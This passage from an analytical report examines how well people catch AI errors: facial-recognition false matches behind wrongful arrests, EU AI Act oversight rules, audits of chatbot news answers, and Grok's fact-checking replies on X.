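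This count includes only cases that journalists, lawyers and campaigners have found, so the true number could be much higher. Defendants may never learn that police used the software. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* reports that the detective in Osorio's case, Ryan Kilmer, wrote in the criminal complaint only that he had found the photo with investigative tools. Cases can also take years to surface. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in Oklahoma in June 2021, but her case did not become public until April 2026.

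Like Charlotin's list of court rulings, the count of known wrongful arrests cannot give an error rate without figures for how many searches American police run and how many lead to an arrest. British police run more than 25,000 searches a month on one national database, according to Home Office figures in Eurasia Review. If American police search on a similar scale, known wrongful arrests follow a tiny share of searches, but a substantial share of the arrests that result from searches could still be wrong.

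Most of the people in the known cases are Black, though Dillon is white. The ACLU attributes this pattern to bias in the algorithms, and most of the algorithms that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested have shown some bias. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* notes that the top-ranked algorithms now perform very similarly across demographic groups. A less biased algorithm would spread false matches more evenly across groups, but an investigator would still have to notice them.

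### What the law asks of the human

American courts have mostly dealt with the problem after an arrest. On 6 November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith allowed Osorio's lawsuit against Kilmer to proceed. He ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also refused, at this stage, to grant Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from personal liability unless they broke clearly established law. Kilmer denies wrongdoing. In 2025 a different judge dismissed a suit by Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police had arrested when she was eight months pregnant (Insurance Journal, 2025).

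The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, instead sets duties that apply before anything goes wrong. Article 14 requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and "disregard, override or reverse" that output in any particular situation. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on it, a tendency the article calls automation bias.

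For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, Article 14 also says that nobody may act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police could therefore be exempt, although a false match in their work can lead to jail. Even then, Article 26 bars them from taking a decision with adverse legal effects on a person based solely on the output of a retrospective search.

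None of these duties binds police yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including remote biometric identification.

The two-person rule might not have saved Dillon even if Florida had adopted it. Walters passed on Dillon's name, and O'Connell compared the mugshot with the footage and was convinced. A court might decide that this was not separate verification, since O'Connell knew about the 93 per cent match before he looked. Separate checks would help more, unless the checkers' errors were correlated. According to the ACLU's complaint, professional face examiners make errors about 30 per cent of the time on simulated tasks. If each of two checkers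 wrongly confirmed 30 per cent of false matches, and their errors were independent, both would confirm only 9 per cent of false matches. If the same close lookalikes fooled both, the figure would stay at 30 per cent. The errors are probably correlated to some degree, because the software selects lookalikes.

### Whether informed overseers catch errors

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms in government, surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and others require the human's involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that research gives little reason to expect people to oversee algorithms well, because they defer to wrong advice, overrule right advice, and often fail to tell one from the other even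 when given an explanation.

His second objection is that a promise of oversight can itself do harm. It lets an agency adopt a faulty system on the assurance that somebody will catch the mistakes, and when nobody does, the official assigned to oversee the system gets the blame. He proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review that case before the agency could adopt the system.

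The police cases fit much of this argument. Under Jacksonville Beach's written order, FACES results were "strictly investigative leads", and officers had to make their own identification. According to the complaint, the order did not specify what evidence they needed before seeking a warrant. Florence had a similar policy. So did West Fargo and the state of North Dakota, according to a lawsuit by Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman who spent six months in jail after a false match (Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*). However, when an officer recognises a bad match and drops it, there is no arrest to report, so these cases cannot show how often oversight fails.

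One possible remedy is to help overseers understand how the system reached its answer, but this can have mixed effects. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) describes an online experiment in which 200 people judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000, and could change their answers after seeing an AI's recommendation. About half also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI. The researchers had manipulated some of the data so that the AI was right only half the time.

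On average, participants changed a right answer to a wrong one about once and a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times, so the AI reduced their score by 0.4 correct answers out of twelve. Those who found the AI more transparent followed its wrong advice more often. They also considered it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with more mistakes. After the researchers accounted for these attitudes, transparency was associated with fewer mistakes, but this benefit (−0.26 on their scale) was smaller than the harm associated with the attitudes (+0.43).

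The finding needs some caution because transparency here means how clear participants found the AI, which the researchers measured but did not assign. They did assign the explanations at random, but these had a correlation of only 0.105 with switching to a wrong answer, which could be chance in a sample of 200. Participants who found the AI transparent followed more of its right advice as well as more of its wrong advice, to almost exactly the same extent. The study is better evidence that people rely more on an AI they feel they understand than that explanations make them worse at spotting its errors. A figure such as "93% match" could give the same feeling of understanding to an investigator who does not know what the percentage measures.

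Laboratory studies like this one cannot show how well officers check results on duty, and the figures that police forces publish do not show this either. Police in Western Australia reported scanning more than 905,000 faces in a 2026 trial of live face recognition. The system gave 209 alerts, eight of them wrong. The wrong alerts were 0.0009 per cent of the faces scanned but nearly 4 per cent of all alerts, and the second figure matters more to an officer deciding whether to stop someone. To measure oversight, the police would also need to report how many of the eight wrong alerts officers caught before acting on them.

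Detroit gives a rough indication of the effect of a stricter rule. Under a 2024 legal settlement, its police need evidence independent of the face recognition match to obtain a warrant, and they cannot rely on a match followed only by a photo line-up. Searches have fallen by 91 per cent since 2023, according to OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026), another AI-generated summary. Fewer searches should mean fewer false matches, but the fall does not show that officers have become better at recognising them.

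### Evidence, time and authority

Defenders of human oversight can reply that these failures happened because the conditions for review were poor. A reviewer with independent evidence, enough time and the authority to reject the result can do much better than one who just approves a machine's answer. The outcomes for Dillon and Osorio support this, since both cleared themselves by showing that they had been at work, which required no skill at comparing faces. But as in the welfare cases, the accused had to supply the proof, and both had already been in jail.

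In Dillon's case, three officials could have stopped the error before the arrest.

| | Independent evidence | Time | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters, who reported the match | Apparently none beyond the pictures | Up to 18 days | Could have reported it as a weak lead |
| O'Connell, who investigated | Dillon's denial and scar, his distant home, the licence-plate search, the manager's remark | Seven and a half months | Could have dropped Dillon as a suspect |
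| The judge, who signed the warrant | None, because the application left it out | At most a day or so | Could have refused the warrant |

The judge lacked independent evidence and probably time. O'Connell had all three of the defenders' conditions, so they are not enough on their own. If the allegations are right, he also needed to be willing to doubt a result that seemed to solve his case. Warnings might encourage such doubt, as the nudges tested on physicians did to some extent, but an officer who has already told a suspect that he is convinced may find it hard to change his mind.

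A disclosure rule would depend less on the investigator's state of mind. In Osorio's case, Meredith saw "good reason" to believe that no warrant would have been issued if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified his suspect. The Jacksonville Beach order contained no rule on what officers must tell a judge about the limits of face recognition. If O'Connell had been required to report the poor quality of the pictures and the evidence in Dillon's favour, the judge could have weighed them even though O'Connell did not.

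## AI assistants that answer questions about the news

People who ask a chatbot about the news have no duty to check its answers, unlike judges, lawyers and police officers, who must check the evidence they act on. They also have no opposing lawyer to point out the chatbot's mistakes. In 2025 a group of public broadcasters graded thousands of these answers.

### The broadcasters' test

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, organised the test with the BBC and published the results that October in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages. Between 24 May and 10 June they put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?". Each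 prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks for the test.

In all, 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them. They looked at accuracy, sourcing, context, whether the answer separated opinion from fact, and whether it added a slant that its source did not have. They rated each answer on each point as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. A significant accuracy issue was one that could materially mislead the reader.

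The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45 per cent of answers. Sourcing issues were the most common (31 per cent), followed by accuracy (20 per cent) and context (14 per cent). An answer with every fact right but no link to a specific article counted as having a significant sourcing issue, so the 45 per cent is not the share of answers that were false.

The last three columns below are calculated from the study's counts.

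| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Facts, apart from quotations | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |

Gemini did by far the worst overall. Its main fault was that 42 per cent of its answers had no direct link to a source. It had the fewest serious factual errors, but not when the journalists also counted misquotations. Without Gemini, the overall share of answers with a significant issue would fall from 45 to about 34 per cent.

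### Kinds of error

Some answers contained invented quotations, which judges also find in legal briefs. When the BBC asked why Birmingham's refuse collectors had gone on strike, Perplexity's answer quoted a city council spokesperson. The quotation was not in the article the answer cited, and the BBC could not find it anywhere else. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12 per cent had significant issues with those quotations.

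Other answers were out of date. Pope Francis died in April 2025, but in late May three of the assistants still named him as the current pope. One of them, Copilot, gave the date of his death in the same answer.

Gemini made incorrect or unverifiable claims about sources in 54 per cent of its answers, while no other assistant did so in more than 4 per cent. For example, when the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked how the recent Los Angeles fires had started, Gemini credited the main points of its answer to CBC News, but none of its five links led there.

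The assistants sometimes presented opinion as fact. For example, Copilot's answer to Czech Radio stated that NATO membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history, which was a view that the politician Alexandr Vondra had expressed in an interview.

An answer can also mislead by leaving something out. ChatGPT's answer to the Belgian broadcaster VRT stated that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024, or about 11 per cent. Both counts were in the source, but the answer omitted that the researchers had been able to investigate only 29 of the events in detail. Climate change had intensified 25 of those 29, or 86 per cent.

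Readers are unlikely to catch mistakes like these. The journalists reported that checking a single answer could take several hours. The assistants also gave little sign of doubt, and declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, a total that includes extra questions some broadcasters added.

### False headlines under the BBC's name

People who use a chatbot know that they are reading a chatbot's answer, but an AI summary of news alerts can look like the publisher's own words. In late 2024 Apple introduced an iPhone feature that used AI to condense several notifications from one app into a short summary, shown beside that app's icon. In December, a summary of BBC News alerts falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering an American health insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC had never reported this. A summary of New York Times alerts said that the Israeli prime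 minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had been arrested, when the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant. In January, before Luke Littler had played in the final of the world darts championship, another BBC summary said that he had won the title.

After the BBC complained, Apple promised to label the summaries more clearly. Later in January 2025, it suspended them for news and entertainment apps.

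The BBC's alerts had been accurate, so it had nothing of its own to correct. It could not see which readers had received the false version, and only Apple could change the software. Readers who believed the summary were misinformed but had no reason to think worse of the BBC, while those who knew it was wrong might well blame the BBC, whose icon appeared beside it.

Chatbots can do similar damage when they name a source. In the broadcasters' test, 15 per cent of the answers that referred to a participating broadcaster's content contained significant inaccuracies about that content. Norway's NRK found that chatbots had invented links to its website, and feared that readers who followed such a link on a divisive subject would think NRK had quietly removed a story.

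Reeves (2026), in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite*, reports survey evidence that publishers play a crucial part in making AI answers plausible. If so, citing an outlet makes a chatbot's answer more credible, and the outlet may lose trust when the answer is wrong. In BBC research that the EBU and BBC cite, 42 per cent of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. These adults were predicting their own reaction, so the figure doesn't measure an actual loss of trust. To measure that, researchers could show some readers a wrong answer that cites the BBC and others the same answer with no source, then ask both groups how far they trust the BBC.

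### How many people get news this way

The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026* surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that 10 per cent of respondents used chatbots for news each week, up from 7 per cent a year earlier. The figure was 17 per cent among people aged 18 to 24. Only 1 per cent of all respondents called chatbots their main source of news.

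Estimates of how many people use AI for news depend heavily on the question asked. The Reuters Institute found that 4 per cent of people in Britain used chatbots for news weekly (Al Jazeera's *الذكاء الاصطناعي وسيط إخباري جديد.. الثقة تحدد سرعة الانتشار*), while the media regulator Ofcom found that 21 per cent had used AI for news in the past month (Press Gazette's *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*). Ofcom asked about a longer period and about AI in general, whereas the Reuters Institute counted only standalone chatbots. Many more people come across AI answers without looking for them. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 57 per cent of people across nine countries had seen AI-generated answers or summaries in a search engine in the past week.

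People who use chatbots for news trust them more than people who don't. In the *Digital News Report*, 44 per cent of users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17 per cent of non-users. In the survey that Simon describes, 72 per cent of people who used AI for news trusted it. This figure may be higher because the survey asked a different question in fewer countries. But only 21 per cent of its respondents said they used AI because it was more reliable than other sources, while 64 per cent said they used it because it was fast and easy.

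Among people who get news from chatbots, 42 per cent say they always or often click through to the original source, according to Press Gazette. The Decoder reports a figure of only 4 per cent, but that is a share of all respondents. Only 10 per cent of respondents use chatbots for news, and 42 per cent of that group is about 4 per cent of everyone. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) gives a lower figure of one in four for ChatGPT users. All of these figures are self-reported and may overstate how often people open the sources.

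### Tests of newer models

The EBU and BBC do not seem to have run a second international round. In July 2026 the EBU was still using the 2025 figures to call for rules on AI companies (Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026)). The BBC had run a smaller test of its own in December 2024, and the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51 per cent in that test to 37 per cent in the BBC's part of the 2025 study.

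The two tests are weak evidence about newer models. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o both times, and the BBC used paid versions of three of the assistants in the first test but free ones in the second. The share of answers with significant accuracy issues fell only from 31 to 25 per cent, which could be chance with 362 answers in one round and 237 in the other.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has since tested newer models more often, putting 22 questions to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, the models usually answered correctly and generally did not repeat well-established falsehoods, but their answers sometimes changed from one day to the next. When Full Fact asked when England had last won a major football trophy, several models gave the right year,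 2025, on some days and 2022 on others. In September DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July.

Two tests before the American elections of November 2026 gave very different results. In one, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) put real voters' questions to seven AI products and found a clear factual error in 5.1 per cent of answers, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). When the questions were about how to vote, 13.9 per cent of answers were wrong or outdated, including about one in three of Claude's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that IFPG had run part of the test through a programming interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive. IFPG replied that it had compared the interface with the ordinary website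 and found similar results.

Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, found at least one factual error in nearly 40 per cent of election answers, almost eight times the share IFPG found. Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026) notes that the news agency AFP, which reported the result, did not state how many questions the company asked or how it scored the answers. Differences between the tests probably explain more of the gap than differences between the chatbots. The broadcasters found significant accuracy issues in 20 per cent of answers in 2025, and IFPG found clear errors in 5 per cent in 2026, but for the same reason these figures cannot show that assistants have improved fourfold.

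### Objections to the audits

The journalists who graded answers in the 2025 study worked for organisations with an interest in the result. Public broadcasters compete with assistants for audiences, and CBC/Radio-Canada is among the Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Hiding the assistants' names prevented favouritism between them, but the journalists still knew that every answer came from AI. Staff at each broadcaster checked the significant issues their colleagues had recorded, which could remove unfair criticisms, but these staff worked for the same interested organisations.

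This objection matters less for findings that anyone can check, such as whether Francis was still pope, than for findings about whether an answer gave enough context, which is partly a matter of taste. The share of answers with significant issues ranged from 26 per cent at one broadcaster to 67 per cent at another, and the EBU and BBC accept that differences in grading probably explain part of this range. Outside graders could measure how much of it by marking a random sample of the same answers.

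The wording of the prompts may have mattered more. They began by asking for a particular broadcaster's reporting, such as Czech Radio's, which few people do. The EBU and BBC suggest that this request may have led Gemini to name broadcasters it had not used, so its sourcing might look better in ordinary use. Other features of the test favoured the assistants. The questions were not designed to trick them, and the organisers had to choose the questions too early to include stories that were still breaking.

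AI companies also change these products faster than broadcasters can organise a study. By the time the results came out in October 2025, OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with a version of GPT-5 as the free default, so the exact percentages describe products that people no longer use. Daily testing like Full Fact's keeps up with these changes better. It also shows how much answers vary, which a study can't measure if it asks each question only once.

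The study's most serious gap is that it does not show how often articles written by journalists would have failed the same checks. Graders could have marked short answers by reporters alongside the chatbots' answers, without knowing which were which. The EBU and BBC reply that news organisations have procedures for correcting their errors, which is a real advantage but does not show how many errors they make.

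AI assistants can also be compared with what people would otherwise use. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put 30 questions based on Russian, Chinese and Iranian propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled (Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, although AI summaries above search results did worse, according to Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda*. The test covers only one kind of question, but it shows that an unreliable assistant can still be better than the search engine a reader would have used instead.

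### Evidence of harm to public knowledge

An error in an answer harms public knowledge only if people believe it and would otherwise have been better informed. In an invented example, 1,000 people ask an assistant about a news story, and 800 come away with the right answer and 200 with a wrong one. With a search engine, 600 would have found the right answer, 50 would have found a wrong one, and 350 would have given up. The assistant leaves 200 more people correctly informed and 150 more misinformed. Testing only the assistant's answers would measure its 20 per cent error rate but not these differences from the search engine.

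Researchers could measure how assistants affect what people know about the news by randomly assigning people to follow it for a month with or without one, and then testing them. The test should record how sure people are of their wrong answers, since someone who knows they are unsure can still look up the answer. It should also check whether people who used the same assistant make the same mistakes, because friends who share a mistake will not correct each other.

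Surveys that compare users with non-users are a poor way to measure the effect of chatbots, because people who use them for news tend to be younger and more interested in it. Trust in news fell to 37 per cent in 2026, its lowest level since the Reuters Institute began measuring it in 2015, but the fall does not show what AI contributed either.

Harm can be measured more directly in elections, because a false belief can keep someone from voting. When Forum AI asked Gemini 3.6 Flash for the deadline to request a postal ballot in Pennsylvania, the model gave election day, a week after the true deadline. Election offices could ask people whose requests arrive late where they got the date. If chatbot users missed the deadline more often than similar voters who had looked it up elsewhere, that would be good evidence of harm.

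## Asking a chatbot on X whether a post is true

On the social network X, a user can check a post by replying to it, tagging Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and asking something like "is this true?". Grok answers in a public reply. The search company Perplexity runs a similar account. Because everyone in the thread can see the answer, people can tag a chatbot to correct a post as well as to ask about it. Caramancion (2026), in *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X*, starts from the observation that people who correct others in public often face hostility. A user who tags Grok can avoid contradicting the poster directly.

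Grok joined conversations on X on 7 March 2025. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) is the largest study of fact-checking requests to chatbots on X, and its totals have changed between versions. An early version, as described by Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, counted 447,083 posts that tagged Grok to check another post between March and September 2025. It estimated almost 1.4 million requests to Grok and Perplexity when other wordings were included. The February 2026 version gives 1,671,841 requests in English from February to September. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites a September 2026 version that gives 1,555,275.

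Such requests made up 7.6 per cent of all interactions with the two bots. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) put the share at 17.8 per cent in a sample of 169,137 exchanges from Grok's first three months. It covered all languages and used an AI model to sort the prompts by purpose, so the two shares are not directly comparable.

### How often the bots agree with anyone

Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6 per cent of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6 per cent, one rated the post true and the other false, so at least one of them was wrong each time.

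Renault and colleagues also compared the bots with professional fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5 per cent of the time and Perplexity 57.7 per cent, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0 per cent of the time. In the September version, which used 188 posts and three hired fact-checkers, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker almost as often (57.9 per cent) as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3 per cent).

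Grok's 54.5 per cent agreement with fact-checkers does not measure its accuracy, because fact-checkers who disagree with one another cannot all be right. If every verdict is either true or false and fact-checkers err independently, two of them will agree 64 per cent of the time when each is right about 76 per cent of the time. A bot that never erred would then agree with a fact-checker only 76 per cent of the time. This is only an illustration, because the real ratings were not all simply true or false.

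The other benchmark is Community Notes, the short corrections that X shows under a post once raters who usually disagree both find them helpful. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) cites the same study's finding that the bots called 21 to 28 per cent of posts true although Community Notes had deemed them misleading. Some of those notes may be wrong, but perhaps more of the disagreements arise because a true statement can still mislead people. In a later sample of displayed notes on posts that Grok had judged true, Wack and Warren found that 37.4 per cent dealt with framing, context, outdated information or side details without disputing the central claim. If the same share applied to the earlier posts, the bots would have contradicted the note's main point in about 13 to 18 per cent of cases. Community Notes also can't show how often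 bots reject true posts, because X displays only notes that call a post misleading.

### What a verdict does to belief

In an older experiment, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, randomly assigned people to see political headlines with or without fact-checks from a popular LLM. The model correctly identified 90 per cent of the false headlines, but its fact-checks did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, whereas fact-checks written by humans did.

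The model's other verdicts explain much of this. When it wrongly labelled a true headline false, people believed the headline less. When it was unsure about a false headline, people believed the headline more, perhaps because they assumed a machine would have spotted a real falsehood. In an invented example, people see ten false and ten true headlines. The model labels nine of the false headlines correctly, which lowers belief in each by 10 points, and is unsure about the tenth, which raises belief in it by 10. Belief in false headlines falls by 8 points on average. The model also labels five of the true headlines false, which lowers belief in each by 10 points, so belief in true headlines falls by 5 points on average. People become only 3 points better at telling the two apart, although the model labels 90 per cent of the false headlines correctly.

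The closest thing to a replication with newer models is the survey experiment by Renault and colleagues, with 1,592 participants in the United States. The bots' verdicts made people's beliefs meaningfully more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. For comparison, Glauser describes an experiment in which fact-checkers' warning labels reduced belief in false headlines by nearly 28 per cent. Those labels appeared only on false headlines, so no participant saw a mistaken one, whereas the bots' benefit is net of the harm from their errors. The newer result may be better because the models now recognise more true claims, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

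Republicans and Democrats also responded differently to a verdict when they were told it came from Grok. Naming Perplexity had no such effect, so a general attitude to AI cannot explain the split. Musk's political reputation is a likely explanation. On X, the people who ask Grok for fact-checks are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse is true of Perplexity. If each party consults its own bot, and the two bots directly contradict each other on one post in seven, each side could cite a fact-check that supports its position.

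Some evidence suggests that AI verdicts can reach people who distrust other fact-checkers. Hegemann recruited 1,450 Republicans for an experiment on a simulated social network (*The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation*). According to the LSE USAPP blog (2025), AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement with misinformation from their own side.

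Accuracy is still a problem. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 recent models on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already judged. They conclude that even models that reason at length and search the web need curated evidence to be reliable. Most of the claims were old, and Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* warns that the models could do worse on breaking news.

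### The Boston crowd that Grok dated to 2017

On 18 October 2025, large crowds gathered in American cities for the "No Kings" protests against President Trump. At about 11.35 that morning the news channel MSNBC showed aerial footage of the crowd on Boston Common. By the next day many people on X believed the footage was eight years old.

The error seems to have begun with a draft Community Note. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) traces the draft to Zesty Walnut Grackle, an AI bot that proposes notes. *Fact Check* (Thompson, 2025) reproduces the text, which said the video came from a 2017 protest in Boston and gave three links. None of the links supported the claim, according to Copeland of BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team. Human raters never approved the draft, so it never appeared publicly under the post.

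When people asked about the footage, Grok repeatedly answered that it was from 2017. BBC Verify, quoted in The Alaska Current (2025), concluded that this claim appeared to come from the draft. That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”* (2025) points out that the "multiple fact-checks" supposedly behind this answer did not exist.

Screenshots of the draft note and of Grok's answers then spread together. One account accused MSNBC of the "biggest FRAUD in American history". Senator Ted Cruz of Texas reshared a post by a Democratic senator and asked why Democrats were "dishonestly sending around a video from 2017". The note and Grok's answers seemed to confirm each other, but Grok had probably just repeated the note. In the Dillon case, the McDonald's manager's choice misled the judge in the same way, because the software had put Dillon's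 photo in front of the manager.

Human fact-checkers settled the question within about two days with ordinary methods. Thompson compared landmarks and found that the 2017 crowd had stood in a different part of the Common. She also found that another channel had shown live footage of the same rally 20 minutes before MSNBC did, and MSNBC confirmed the date to her. In *Ted Cruz said MSNBC footage was from 2017*, Jacobson and Tuquero (2025) found similar footage on four Boston-area television stations.

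Grok was giving the right date two days after its first wrong answers. The bot that wrote the draft later posted a correction with a screenshot of its mistake. Cruz's post disappeared, but That's Nonsense found no correction from him. A new answer from Grok helps only people who ask again, and those who had seen a screenshot of the old answer had no reason to ask.

Earlier that year Grok had answered a similar question correctly. During protests in Los Angeles, Cruz reposted a video of burning cars that was actually from 2020. When users asked Grok about it, the bot rejected the claim, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. The senator's critics could therefore cite Grok's correct verdict on old footage, while his supporters could cite its incorrect one.

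### Doubts about true posts

People doubted the Boston footage even though it was genuine. To find out how common such doubts are, Wack and Warren took a 10 per cent sample of posts from January and February 2026 that tagged Grok with phrases such as "is this true". The sample contained 47,899 requests, which implies about 8,000 a day on the whole site. Excluding deleted posts and replies left 29,294 questioned posts. Grok gave a verdict of true or false on 19,042 of them, and it judged 51.4 per cent of those to be true.

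People who check claims for a living or as volunteers rarely confirm them.

| Source of the verdicts | Share that confirm the claim |
|---|---|
| Grok, on the questioned posts | 51.4% |
| Community Notes that contributors wrote on those posts | 27.3% |
| 39 professional fact-checking organisations, 1995–2025 | 8.0% |

Professional fact-checkers choose what to check and look for falsehoods, while Grok answers whatever users ask. Contributors to Community Notes wrote 2,981 notes confirming questioned posts, and raters marked these as helpful more often than notes that called a post misleading (60.6 per cent of ratings against 50.0). X displayed none of the confirming notes, because its rules allow only notes that call a post misleading to appear. Someone who wrongly suspects a true post will therefore seldom find a note or a professional fact-check confirming it.

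The study's main weakness is that the 51.4 per cent figure rests on Grok's own verdicts. Mistakes in both directions would largely cancel out, but a tendency to label false posts true would inflate the figure. If Grok labelled one false post in five true and never made the opposite mistake, only about 39 per cent of the posts would be true. Wack and Warren checked a sample with a Perplexity model. Where it reached a conclusion, it matched 84 per cent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80 per cent of its "false" ones. Using Perplexity's verdicts instead put the share of true posts at 50.2 per cent. This is reassuring if the two models' errors are not correlated, but both may have relied on the same web pages.

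Some users were probably not in doubt. An AI model classed about a quarter of the requests as rhetorical or as containing no question, such as a tag meant to mock the post's author. Leaving these out raised the true share slightly, to 53.2 per cent.

Grok also gave a mixed answer on a fifth of the posts for which the researchers recovered its reply. In a sample of the claims that got mixed answers, Perplexity reached a conclusion on 167 and found 100 accurate. Many of the other 67 may be like the cases in the headline experiment where an uncertain answer about a false claim made people believe it more.

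### Full Fact's tests

In February 2026, Full Fact began a trial separate from the daily chatbot tests it started that July. Before publishing each fact-check, its reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models a neutral question about the claim. They asked again after publication. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. Several of these entries cover more than one model, so there were more than 39 wrong answers.

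About four in five of the errors before publication involved a picture or video. Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model accepted as real a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane. Grok identified a fire near Glasgow Central Station as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv, adding an attack that had not happened to public information about a real war. A few months before the trial, Grok had told users that an AI-generated image of an injured man on a train "appears to be a genuine photo" of a stabbing in England (Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery shows Huntingdon train* (2025)).

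Grok appears in 23 of the 33 entries, more than any other model. But Full Fact does not report how many questions it asked, so its list does not give an error rate for any of the bots. It also asked only about claims that reporters had thought worth checking, which are harder than what users usually ask Grok about. In the sample from early 2026, about 90 per cent of the answered requests concerned a statement of fact, and only 5 per cent were about whether an image or video was authentic.

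The second round of questions, asked after the fact-checks appeared, shows how much the bots depend on people. Every model that had been wrong about the plane window corrected its answer, and several answers cited Full Fact's article. But two Gemini models still called a fake picture of the Earth real. Grok corrected one error in its answer on Zohran Mamdani but introduced another, wrongly stating that he was not the mayor of New York.

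OpenAI said that it took the examples seriously, but that Full Fact had used a programming interface instead of ordinary ChatGPT and had supplied links to posts instead of the images. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, and said that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company tried them. X did not respond.

Google's retest is less convincing than it sounds because the company ran it after Full Fact had contacted it, when the articles debunking the claims were already online for Gemini to find. The complaint about the programming interface is reasonable for ChatGPT and Gemini, but it may not hold for Grok. Renault and colleagues found that versions of Grok accessed through such an interface agreed with fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did.

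### Fast answers that few people see

Grok's great advantage over Community Notes is speed. In early 2026 its median reply came 59 seconds after the question, while the median displayed note on the same posts came 7.3 hours after the first question. Contributors had written no note on 84.4 per cent of the posts users asked about, and only 3.3 per cent had a note on display, so a user who distrusts Grok usually has no note to consult instead.

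But few other people see the answer. Bobek and colleagues found that Grok's median reply had 44 views and no likes or reposts. A note appears under the post itself, so even a late one can reach far more people. If a post gets 100,000 views and a note arrives after the first 80,000, the note still appears in the other 20,000. Thirty Grok replies with 44 views each would get 1,320 views in total.

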